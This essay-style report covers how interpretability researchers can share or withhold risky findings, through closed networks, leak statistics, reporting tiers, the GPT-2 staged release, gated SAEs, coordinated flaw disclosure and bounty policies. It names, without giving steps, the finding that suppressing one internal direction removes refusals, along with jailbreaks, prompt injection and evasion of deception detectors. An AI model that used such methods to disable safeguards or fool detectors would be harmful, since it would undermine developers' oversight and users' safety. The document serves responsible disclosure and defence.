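In his statement for Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, Nate Soares says that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community whose members share research freely with one another, keep it from the rest of the world, and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. The promise would last until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he proposes a network across several organisations.

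Members of such a network could build on one another's work without negotiating access each time. But it would be very hard to check whether they kept a promise not to use the findings to improve capabilities. A member who learned from a confidential paper why a model trains slowly could choose better settings for the next training run without mentioning the paper to anyone. This would be harder to detect than forwarding the paper, which may leave a trace.

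Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay disagreed about whether such a promise could work inside an AI company. One pointed out that Anthropic, in the commenter's view the biggest publisher of interpretability research at the time, had not committed to avoiding capabilities advances. Another replied that Anthropic's interpretability team should be judged separately from the rest of the company. The first commenter doubted this, because people want to produce work that excites their colleagues, and at an AI company this is often work that improves models. If that is right, the network would need promises from employers as well as individuals. Excluding company teams would avoid the problem, but those teams are the best placed to repair closed models.

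A closed community would also have difficulty recruiting people whose jobs depend on publication. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne thought that substantially speeding up alignment research would require many existing academics, who would publish one way or another.

A commenter on Soares's post suggested central lists of trusted people and organisations, common security levels for communication, confidentiality agreements, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter had no better solution and hoped somebody would start testing these measures. No such interpretability network appears to have been publicly documented since, although members of a successful one might choose not to publicise it. The best-documented arrangements, such as Conjecture's disclosure levels, belong to single organisations.

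### How long a group can keep a secret

Conjecture justifies its strict rules with a simple calculation. If each of N people keeps a secret with probability p, and their chances are independent, then:

chance that nobody leaks it = p^N

The table applies this formula to groups of three sizes.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
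| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Even if each person is 95% likely to keep a finding secret, a group of 30 will probably leak it. A researcher who wants a 90% chance of keeping the secret could tell ten people who are each 99% reliable, but only two who are each 95% reliable.

Wasil and colleagues give a similar example for a large company. If each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the chance of a leak is 92% when 500 people know it. For 100 people, the chance of a leak is about 39%. Wasil and colleagues give it as 60%, which is the chance that the secret is kept.

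Independence means that one person's lapse doesn't change the probability of anyone else's. This is unrealistic for a group that shares a file server, because one break-in exposes everybody's copy. If a shared cause like this accounts for half of each person's 5% risk, the chance that a group of 30 keeps the secret rises from 21% to about 45%, because many of the failures happen together. Differences between people can also matter. If 29 members never leak and one keeps secrets only 70% of the time, the group has a 70% chance of keeping the secret even though its members' average reliability is 99%.

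The longer a finding must stay secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret for one year, and the risk stays constant, a group of 30 has a 74% chance of keeping it for a year, 22% for five years and 5% for ten. Restricted circulation therefore suits findings that need to stay secret only for a limited time, such as a weakness that a developer is repairing. It is less suitable for an insight into how models learn, which may remain useful to capability researchers for many years.

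Additional secrets have a similar effect. If 30 people each have a separate 1% chance of leaking each of five secrets, the chance that all five stay secret is also 22%. Conjecture's percentages are for a person keeping all of the company's secrets, so they would presumably fall as secrets accumulated. Classifying whole projects keeps the number of secrets down, but it makes more material secret than necessary.

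Conjecture also expects people to leak more when they feel stressed or isolated, especially if their main project is secret and their trusted friends don't know about it. An independent researcher who works alone on a single finding could easily be in that position. Telling one trustworthy colleague adds another person who could leak the finding, but it may make the researcher less likely to leak it.

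The formula treats every leak as equally serious. A vague remark at a conference usually does less damage than a working script posted online, so the chance of a harmful leak is lower than the chance of any leak.

### What each part of a finding gives away

To publish only part of a finding, researchers first divide it into parts. The table shows this division for the discovery that one internal direction controls refusal in several open-weight chat models.

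| Part | In the refusal case | Value to a defender | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A single direction controls refusal | Warns that the safeguard is fragile | Indicates where to look |
| Evidence | Refusal rates before and after the change, for each model | Helps to judge whether the claim is true and which models need attention | Identifies the easiest targets |
| Method | How to find the direction and suppress it | Allows testing of other models and work on countermeasures | Allows a competent programmer to repeat the attack |
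| Code | A script that carries out the method | Saves time and settles details that the text leaves unclear | Helps people who could not have written it |
| Artefacts | The direction for a named model, or a copy without refusals | Provides a ready-made test case | Works immediately and requires little skill |

A developer's safety team can usually write its own code from a clear description of the method, whereas many attackers cannot. Withholding the code and artefacts therefore often hinders attackers more than defenders. But this protection ends when somebody else writes and shares the code, as happened with the findings on refusal.

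Other findings need a different split between what is published and what is withheld. For a deception detector, the trained probe is the main thing to withhold. For an insight into how models learn, the claim itself may contain nearly everything of value, so withholding the code achieves little.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as detectors of risky requests, publishes numerical scores but not the text of the requests, some of which contain sensitive instructions. It also replaces the labels in the main set of scores with opaque identifiers and withholds the key that links them to the restricted data. The paper acknowledges that someone who already has the private data could still use exact scores to identify the requests. That risk seems small, since such a person already has the sensitive material. The larger drawback is that outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the experiment.

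Researchers who withhold code have not necessarily considered misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examines 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half of the papers released source code or prompts, and 70% of those recognised that the work was dual-use, compared with 44% of the papers that withheld this material. The papers that withheld it took no other concrete countermeasure. The study covers a field neighbouring interpretability, and some authors may withhold code because it is untidy or belongs to their employer. Interpretability researchers can avoid this ambiguity by stating what they withheld, why, and whether others can request it.

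### Why naming a result can be enough

A short claim can save other people most of the work of discovery. Suppose a researcher wants to know what controls a behaviour and has 40 plausible ideas, one of which is right, and each takes a week to test. Testing them in random order takes about 20 weeks on average, but someone who reads which idea is right needs only one week to test it. Knowing that an answer exists also encourages people who would not have started such a long search.

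Naming a result comes close to revealing how to reproduce it only when the remaining work is easy. Interpretability researchers already knew how to average activations and subtract one average from another, so for them the sentence "a single direction controls refusal" was close to a recipe. Naming a result reveals much less when the difficult part is collecting data, paying for computation or making complicated software work.

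A researcher can sometimes publish a vaguer claim, such as "a change to the weights that takes little compute removes a safeguard from several open models". This warns developers without identifying the mechanism, so a reader would still have to test most of the 40 ideas to find it. But nobody outside the team can check the claim, and a developer cannot design a specific defence from it. The researcher would still have to share the full finding privately with someone able to use it.

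### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI models, published a written scheme for such decisions in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether AI systems could help people to create or use biological threats. It assigns information to three tiers:

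- Public disclosure covers the research question, scientific domain, models tested, high-level methods and findings, participant profiles, example tasks, analysis methodology and study limitations. It also covers the methods and results of tests that use public benchmarks.
- Disclosure among trusted networks covers fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis of the results, and techniques used to enhance a model's abilities. The recipients may include government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers.
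- Private disclosure covers specific model vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. Only those who need the information for a decision receive it, such as the developer or a national security agency.

The scheme is precautionary, so information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard. About half of the entries can change tier depending on the results. For example, a report would normally name the models tested, but might omit a name if the results could help someone cause serious biological harm.

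The next table shows how well some of these entries fit interpretability.

| Entry | Usual tier | Interpretability counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question and limitations | Public | The same | Yes |
| High-level findings | Public | The claim | Only if the claim does not reveal the method |
| In-depth methods | Trusted networks | The procedure for finding a direction or circuit | For safety-critical cases; most routine methods can be public |
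| Model enhancements | Trusted networks | Steering that brings out a hidden ability | Yes, with the same disagreement about openness |
| Specific vulnerabilities | Private | A way to disable a safeguard | Yes for closed models, less well for open-weight ones |
| Private datasets | Private | Texts used to train or test a detector | Yes, if the detector is to remain a useful test |
| Participant profiles | Public | Usually none | No |

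The Frontier Model Forum suggests that information about a vulnerability could go to more people after a patch, or after a preset time such as 12 months. Waiting works for a closed model if its developer fixes the vulnerability in that time, but not for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Many of the experts behind the tiers wanted model enhancements to be public, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum's compromise is to report general principles or the hours spent on the enhancement. An interpretability researcher could similarly report how long it took to disable a safeguard without describing the method, which would help others judge the danger.

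Some of the experts also wanted more transparency when a report claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The closest equivalent in interpretability is the claim that a detector found no sign of deception. If that claim is wrong, people may trust an unsafe model, so outsiders have a strong reason to check it. But publishing the detector would allow developers to train against it. Having an outside evaluator check the claim confidentially is probably the best compromise.

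The scheme has no entry for findings that advance AI capabilities as a side effect, such as an account of learning that helps someone design a stronger model. Some of its reasons for keeping training data private are commercial, and a researcher who adapts the scheme should keep those separate from safety reasons.

### What OpenAI learned from staging GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is an early and well-documented case of partial publication in AI. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the company released the language model in four sizes over nine months:

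| Date in 2019 | Model size |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but released only the smallest of the four models and withheld the training data. It feared that people would use the larger models to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. In May, it released part of the training data and a collection of text written by all four models. Researchers could use the text to build detectors before they had access to the largest models.

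OpenAI also gave four outside organisations early access for research. Cornell University, for instance, studied how easily the model's text could mislead people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model.

The company found people discussing misuse on public forums, but very few explicit plans and no clear sign that anyone was sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention after the February announcement, and thought the people involved had little technical understanding. The warnings about misuse may therefore have prompted some of this discussion.

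These observations do not show whether the delay prevented harm, because little misuse might have occurred even if OpenAI had released everything in February. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that public forums also reveal very little about states or sophisticated criminals.

The published paper contained enough detail for others to attempt their own versions of the model. Connor Leahy, then a student at the Technical University of Munich and later Conjecture's chief executive, planned to release his but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Brown University students who wanted to show that withholding the model was futile published theirs in August, about three months before OpenAI released its largest model. By November, OpenAI had accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the model.

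Before February, OpenAI did not know how soon other laboratories would develop similar systems, and it could find out little about how far later replications had progressed. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended better communication between organisations, since the effect of withholding work depends on what others are about to publish.

GPT-2 was easy to release in stages because it came in several sizes. Interpretability findings are seldom as easy to divide. A researcher could first publish a result for a small or outdated model while privately checking whether newer models have the same weakness. But if the method works on newer models without modification, publishing the first result reveals the whole finding.

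### Gated releases in interpretability

The interpretability company Goodfire tried a gated release in late 2024. Its Ember service lets customers find and adjust features inside language models. A feature is a pattern of activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Goodfire finds features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many such patterns, only a few of which are active at once.

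McGrath explains in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company removed features associated with dangerous, explicit or malicious content before releasing Ember. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features could apply by email, and Goodfire would assess each request. The company also filtered what users typed and what the models produced.

Goodfire published this account on 23 December 2024. On 10 January 2025, it announced the open release of the SAEs behind the service in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Goodfire reported removing about 30% of the features from the smaller model's SAE and 3.5% from the larger model's. These figures include dead features, which never become active, so they do not show how much of either SAE was harmful.

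Goodfire did not believe that openly releasing SAEs for leading open models made a meaningful difference to risk. This is plausible for these models, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train another SAE and keep every feature. Filtering out features offers more protection in the hosted service, where Goodfire controls access to both the model and the features. A researcher who wants to restrict access to an interpretability tool should check whether the intended users could rebuild it from public weights.

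### Newcomers, errors and duplicated work

Restricted circulation is particularly hard on newcomers. Hobbhahn and Chan note that private documents usually don't reach people who are new to the field. Newcomers miss other researchers' findings, and if they keep their own work private, they lose the most obvious way to attract an employer's attention.

Application systems like McGrath's at least let strangers ask for access. Solaiman and colleagues found that negotiating each agreement separately took a lot of work, and suggested vetting people once so that they could use several models under the same terms. A similar system for interpretability findings would help independent researchers if approval did not depend on personal connections, but someone would have to pay for the vetting.

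Secrecy also lets mistakes go uncorrected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that other scientists cannot reproduce a claim without the code behind it. Members of a closed circle can check one another's work but may have little time to replicate it. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking one recipient to repeat the main experiment from the written method, without the original code.

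*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a more formal solution for conference papers. Authors would list each safety claim, its scope, the material needed to evaluate it and the level of disclosure they want. A confidential panel would examine sensitive material and could overrule an author who considered it too sensitive to publish. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could use the evidence as context, but not to claim that a model's safeguards were adequate or that the model fell below a danger threshold.

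The panel is meant to stop authors from avoiding scrutiny by calling ordinary evidence sensitive. It would require trusted reviewers and a secure way to show them the material, which small workshops might struggle to provide. But researchers can apply the same principle without a panel by making weaker claims when readers cannot see the evidence.

Secrecy can also lead two groups to spend months on the same problem. Partial publication adds another risk. One team may publish a method without naming the vulnerable model, while another names the model but withholds the method. Each decision may look cautious on its own, but a reader can combine the two papers. A contact who knows about both projects could notice this. When Conjecture collaborates on a secret project, the information-hazard coordinator at each organisation has access to it. Independent researchers have no equivalent contact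 unless they share a mentor or approach the same safety organisation.

### Credit for unpublished work

Researchers who withhold a finding may lose credit for it if somebody else publishes it. To prove when they had the result, they could use the timestamped private repository that Wasil and colleagues propose, or post a hash of the paper. An independent service has to record the hash and the date, because a researcher could backdate a hash in their own notes. The hashed file must also name the authors and stay unchanged, since any edit would alter its hash.

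Wasil and colleagues suggest storing timestamps on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very difficult to alter. They also point to social science, where researchers register experiment plans that the public can read only later.

A timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that its authors did the work themselves or that the result is correct. A researcher could also register ten competing explanations and later reveal only the successful one. Listing all earlier registrations when releasing the document would make the claim more convincing.

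If a private paper is to be released once a rival publishes a similar finding, somebody has to judge whether the two findings are similar enough. Automatic release could also be unwise, because the private paper may contain a stronger method or working code that the rival paper lacks. The authors should assess these additions separately.

Wasil and colleagues also worry that their system would delay information useful for safety, so they suggest letting researchers appeal for earlier publication. A timestamp helps even less for someone who needs a job now, because an employer cannot judge the work from its hash. A mentor who has seen the work could vouch for its quality without describing it, although this again favours researchers who have one.

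### What confidentiality agreements can enforce

A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which the recipient promises not to pass on certain information. Charnock and colleagues list these agreements as one way AI companies could share sensitive information with external evaluators. The companies could also redact details not central to the results, or send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

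A good agreement states clearly what is confidential and who may see it. If a recipient breaks the agreement, the other party can seek compensation, and a court may order the recipient to stop. The possibility of legal action also encourages people to take care.

The GPT-2 partnerships show how much control a contract can give a developer. According to Solaiman and colleagues, partners could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially. They had to report on their research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, which gave partners some protection if their results were merely embarrassing. But the published summary names no independent person to settle disputes over what counted as a safety reason. The contract also left partners with unlimited liability, while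 OpenAI's was significantly limited. An independent researcher should be very cautious about accepting such liability terms.

A contract cannot stop people who never signed it from making the same discovery. It also cannot make a recipient forget the finding, so a promise not to use the finding is much harder to enforce than a promise not to forward a file. After a leak, the researcher would have to show who was responsible and might not be able to afford a lawsuit. Compensation would not make the finding secret again, and a public court case could draw more attention to it.

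Informal agreements depend on reputation. Conjecture wrote in 2022 that trust between organisations relied mostly on the threat of a permanently damaged reputation, which seemed sufficient because the alignment field was small. This threat is weaker against people who are leaving the field, and it will probably weaken as the field grows.

Agreements are therefore most useful for making leaks less likely. If signing one raised each recipient's chance of keeping the secret from 95% to 99%, the chance that all members of a group of 30 would keep it would rise from 21% to 74%. Telling only five people would give a 77% chance without any agreement.

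## Coordinated disclosure to those who can fix a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a finding privately to the people who can fix the flaw it describes. Sharing the finding within a trusted group does not by itself fix the flaw. The researchers and the recipients agree on an embargo, a period between the private report and publication. Because the embargo has a purpose and an end date, the finding is less likely to leak than one that a group has to keep secret for years.

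### The procedure in computer security

Computer security has about 30 years of experience with coordinated disclosure, according to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Someone who finds a weakness in a program usually goes through these steps with the vendor, the company that makes it:

1. The researcher sends a private report with the affected version and the steps that trigger the flaw.
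2. The vendor acknowledges the report.
3. The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is.
4. They write and test a fix while both sides keep the details private.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and the flaw becomes public on an agreed date.
6. If the vendor has done nothing by a deadline, the researcher publishes anyway.

A publication deadline gives the vendor a reason to act, since a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little incentive to fix it. Ninety days is a common choice. In 2023, Google researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and waited 90 days before publishing.

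OpenAI has since published how it handles reports of security flaws (OpenAI, 2025). It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then checks the flaw and estimates its impact. OpenAI and the researcher keep the details confidential until there is a fix or an adequate safeguard, then agree on a timeline for publication. OpenAI credits the researcher on request. For flaws in software it distributes, it generally also assigns a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

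Governments have adopted the practice too. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a disclosure process.

### Where the assumptions hold and fail

The procedure depends on four assumptions:

- The researcher can describe the flaw well enough for someone else to find it.
- Someone can fix it.
- The fix can reach the people who use the system.
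- The recipient will use the report to fix the flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to borrowing rules from computer security was mainly about fixing flaws, but an interpretability finding can violate any of the four assumptions behind those rules.

A weakness in the safeguards of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, may satisfy all these conditions. The researcher supplies requests that get past the safeguard, and the developer confirms the problem and adds a monitor that protects every user at once. Even so, the flaw may be harder to describe than a software bug. As Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains, staff who fail to reproduce a report can't tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears only once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of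 seeing it once. Outside interpretability researchers also can't look inside a hosted model, so they can show what it did but can only infer the mechanism from a similar model with public weights.

Trained tendencies are harder to fix. Suppose a researcher finds that a model infers each user's political views and adjusts its factual answers to match. No single line of code causes this, and Cattell and colleagues point out that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A 90-day deadline could easily pass before the developer has anything to release. The researcher should not expect a patch, but a private report is still worthwhile because the developer might use the time to warn users or add a partial safeguard.

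It is hard to get a fix to users of open-weight models, because they may keep their old copies. An embargo still gives the developer time to warn businesses that run the model, so they can add filters around it. With hosted models, users usually can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw after it is repaired, so the researcher needs to save dated evidence before sending the report.

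The same flaw may occur in several developers' models. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws transferable and warn that public reports are riskier when other developers have not yet fixed them. A private report to one company leaves the others exposed, but contacting all of them may not help much. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recount how Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt their language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time.

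Coordinated disclosure is the wrong way to share an insight that makes models more capable, unless the recipient credibly promises not to use it for capabilities. Suppose a researcher discovers why a common architecture learns rare facts slowly and how to make it learn them faster. The developer has nothing to repair, so no fix will end the embargo. Reporting the insight privately would give it to one of the few organisations that can use it on a large scale, and hide it from everybody else.

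### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for machine learning. They start from the CVE system's definition of a vulnerability, which requires an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that treats one group unfairly may have no such weakness, so they propose a broader term, *flaw*, for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

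This definition works only if the developer has stated the intent and scope. Many developers already publish a model card, a short document about a model's purpose and performance. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the card would cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, and would contain two additional statements:

- Intent sets out what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. A malware detector's card might promise, for each large customer, a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1.
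- Scope lists the known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

A report contains one or more inputs, the outputs they produced, and an argument that these outputs contradict the card. The developer first checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour breaches the card. If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the developer would not show the researcher, and can recognise the flaw even if the developer objects.

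When a software vendor rejects a researcher's report of a flaw, the researcher can usually only go public. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for machine learning because every model makes some mistakes, and outsiders can't easily distinguish a real pattern from a biased selection of examples. A panel with access to the developer's data could settle the question without a public argument.

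The proposal would suit some interpretability findings. If a card claimed that a safeguard recognises dangerous requests in any language, a researcher could use the model's activations to find languages where it fails, then send examples. But a researcher who detects traces of a hidden backdoor without knowing what triggers it has no bad outputs to send. That finding would probably fail the initial check, even though it may matter more than most jailbreaks.

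Developers also write their own cards. In one of the paper's example scope statements, a language model has no protections, so prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) do not count as flaws. A developer could exclude most safeguard weaknesses in the same way. Cattell and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a clause that would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the card did not mention it. They do not specify how many people would be enough. The clause would stop a developer from ignoring a popular use of its model, but would not require the developer to promise a sturdy safeguard.

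Cattell and colleagues also want software to check reported examples, add them to the developer's training and test data, and run them again after each update. Repeating the tests is sensible because a repaired flaw can return in a later version. Training on the examples is riskier because the model may learn to pass the test but keep the underlying weakness, as with a published detector. A researcher should hold back some examples to test the repair.

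Most of the evidence for the scheme comes from coordinated disclosure in software. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at DEF CON 32, a hackers' conference held in 2024, with model cards, statistical reports, replies from developers and an independent panel. They published the proposal before the event, so it includes no results. They expect developers and researchers to settle most disputes without the panel, as happens with software. This may be optimistic, since people disagree more about what a model should do than about whether a program leaks passwords.

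### Standard reports, safe harbours and a coordination centre

A year later, 34 researchers from 24 organisations published a broader proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, with Longpre among the lead authors. Longpre and Appel summarise its three parts, which cover what researchers send, how developers treat those researchers, and who passes reports on.

Researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy the behaviour violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, the report should also show how often the bad output appears. This would help with interpretability findings because a developer could see whether an internal mechanism causes a failure in 1% or 80% of relevant cases.

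Developers would set up dedicated reporting programmes and reward people who report safety flaws as well as security bugs. Longpre and Appel consider an ordinary email address inadequate because it doesn't let people report anonymously or track the repair. Developers would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows stated rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) adds that the promise should also cover account bans, which a company can impose much more easily than it can win a lawsuit.

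Safe harbours matter to interpretability researchers because terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering", which fairly describes much of their work. Researchers who study downloaded weights under a permissive licence may never need a safe harbour. But to find out whether a flaw they found there also affects a hosted model, they have to test that model, and could lose access to it for doing so.

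A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might need it, from model developers to businesses that build products on their models. Independent researchers seldom know which products use a given model, so this could save a great deal of work and prevent serious omissions. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

Like the 2024 proposal, the 2025 proposal draws on software security practice and its authors' experience, and does not include a trial of the complete system. Stanford HAI reported in April 2025 that the team was planning a prototype website and talking to partners about a pilot of the centre.

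A follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and those with similar aims collected different information. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied. There was also little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when another company's model could plausibly have the same flaw.

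Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which has to go to the proper authorities instead. Only six fields are compulsory. The researcher can download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI.

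Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before settling on the design, and security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. These tests improved the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also performs only some of the proposed centre's functions. By default it stores nothing, and the researcher controls who receives the report, so nobody sets a common publication date or decides whether a developer deserves more time.

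FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, which should include weaknesses found by studying a model's internals. But it takes its categories from general lists of AI security problems and harms, so a researcher would probably have to explain a faulty circuit in free text and hope that the report reaches someone who understands it.

### What developers accept

Coordinated disclosure depends on having a way to report flaws, but Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 AI vendors they examined had no way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those policies usually covered familiar security problems such as model theft, which was in scope in 90% of them, but 45% covered harmful output and 27% covered jailbreaks.

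The largest developers do better, but by late 2026 none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published a reporting category for findings about a model's internals. Google's company-wide programme covers Google DeepMind's Gemini models.

All three companies reward some security bugs. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules that Google introduced in October 2025, which cover the theft of model parameters but not jailbreaks or alignment issues. Google would therefore not pay someone who studied a model's weights and found a dangerous tendency. It does encourage people to report problems with a model's responses through the feedback tools in its products, but these tools are poorly suited to explaining a circuit.

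Google had given its reasons for not paying for each jailbreak a year earlier. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when a company rewards only the first report. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible. These reasons are fair, but they apply less well to an interpretability finding that explains why a whole class of jailbreaks works, because one such report could replace hundreds of examples.

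Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise excludes adversarial model testing and problems with model responses, but it provides a separate email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules make the same distinction and give a different address. Another programme pays for jailbreaks, but only for attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguards added to Anthropic's models. Anthropic also lists contact with the research community among its ways of learning about safety problems. Such contact is probably the best route for a finding about a model's internals, although it has no published procedure like the one for security bugs.

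OpenAI has come closest to the flaw bounties in the 2025 proposal. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that take control of a user's AI agent, leaks of proprietary information and ways to bypass account restrictions. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards.

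OpenAI may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finding that a monitor ignores one internal signal might meet the second condition, since the developer could add the signal, but a tendency spread across the weights almost certainly would not. The condition makes sense for a bounty, but it excludes some of the problems that interpretability is supposed to find.

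The researcher has to describe the finding in terms of the model's behaviour. A report to a developer's safety address should begin with outputs that anyone can check, then explain the mechanism and how certain the researcher is of it. If the flaw has not yet produced a bad output, the researcher may do better to contact the developer's interpretability team.

These policies give only limited protection. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it decides for itself whether the research qualifies. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether it protects someone who tests a safeguard. Anthropic invites researchers to ask about planned work before they start.

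The developers also differ over publication. Google asks for reasonable notice but says it buys "bugs, not silence". Anthropic supports the right to publish and never restricts reports to other companies about similar flaws in their services, but it asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else until they have its written confirmation. Its own text gives no date after which they may publish without that confirmation, although it also refers them to the guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty.

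OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it reports flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports flaws privately at first, usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, and sets no fixed timeline. But it may publish without consent if the vendor is unreachable, has not acted diligently or seems unlikely to act, if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. It may also inform government security agencies without the vendor's consent.

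OpenAI's procedure for reports about its own products has no matching list of exceptions. OpenAI asks outsiders to keep a vulnerability private while it works on a fix, but does not say what they may do if it never finishes the fix. Independent researchers could reasonably adopt the exceptions OpenAI uses when it reports flaws to others, and state them in the initial report. They could also copy its practice of having a second engineer check each finding before it goes out.

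### How long an embargo should last

A long embargo gives the developer time to repair a flaw but also gives other people time to find it. Nobody appears to have measured how often interpretability researchers find the same thing independently. Google and Anthropic both have rules for duplicate reports in their bounty programmes, which suggests people find the same ordinary bugs independently fairly regularly.

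A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when rediscovery should change the decision. Suppose that the developer needs F months to fix a flaw during an embargo, and that attackers find it independently at a steady rate λ. The average time during which attackers know about the unfixed flaw is:

exposure = F − (1 − e^(−λF)) / λ

If the researcher publishes immediately, attackers know about the flaw from the first day, so the exposure lasts until the fix arrives. But public pressure may make the developer work faster. The table assumes that a fix takes four months if the flaw is disclosed privately and one month if it is published.

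| Chance that attackers find the flaw in any one month | Exposure with an embargo | Exposure after immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months | 1 month |
| 10% | 0.7 months | 1 month |
| 30% | 1.9 months | 1 month |

Immediate publication and an embargo are equally good when the monthly chance of someone else finding the flaw is about 14%. The case for immediate publication depends on the developer working four times as fast in public. If publicity didn't speed up the fix, an embargo would always produce less exposure. A short private deadline may be better than either, because if it persuaded the developer to finish in one month, the exposure would be only about 0.2 months even at the 30% rate. So when other people may soon find a flaw, the researcher should usually shorten the embargo before considering publication without one.

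The calculation treats all attackers alike and leaves out users who could protect themselves if they knew about the flaw. A hospital that uses a vulnerable chatbot, for example, might want to switch it off for a month. The researcher can sometimes help such users by publishing a warning that describes the risk but not the mechanism.

For an open-weight model, the embargo should end once the developer has released a corrected version and had a reasonable time to warn the businesses that run the model. It makes no sense to wait until everyone is safe, because people keep old copies and some exposure never ends.

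If models from several developers share a flaw, the developers need a common publication date. Otherwise the first company to announce a repair may show attackers what to try on the others. With a common date, the slowest developer can delay everyone, so the researcher needs to decide in advance how much delay to accept.

Advances in AI may shorten embargoes generally. OpenAI reports that its systems have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in other people's software, and it expects AI to get better at both finding and patching them. Attackers would then find flaws sooner, while vendors would need less time to fix them. Retraining a model may not speed up as much as patching a program, which would leave developers of open-weight models in a harder position.

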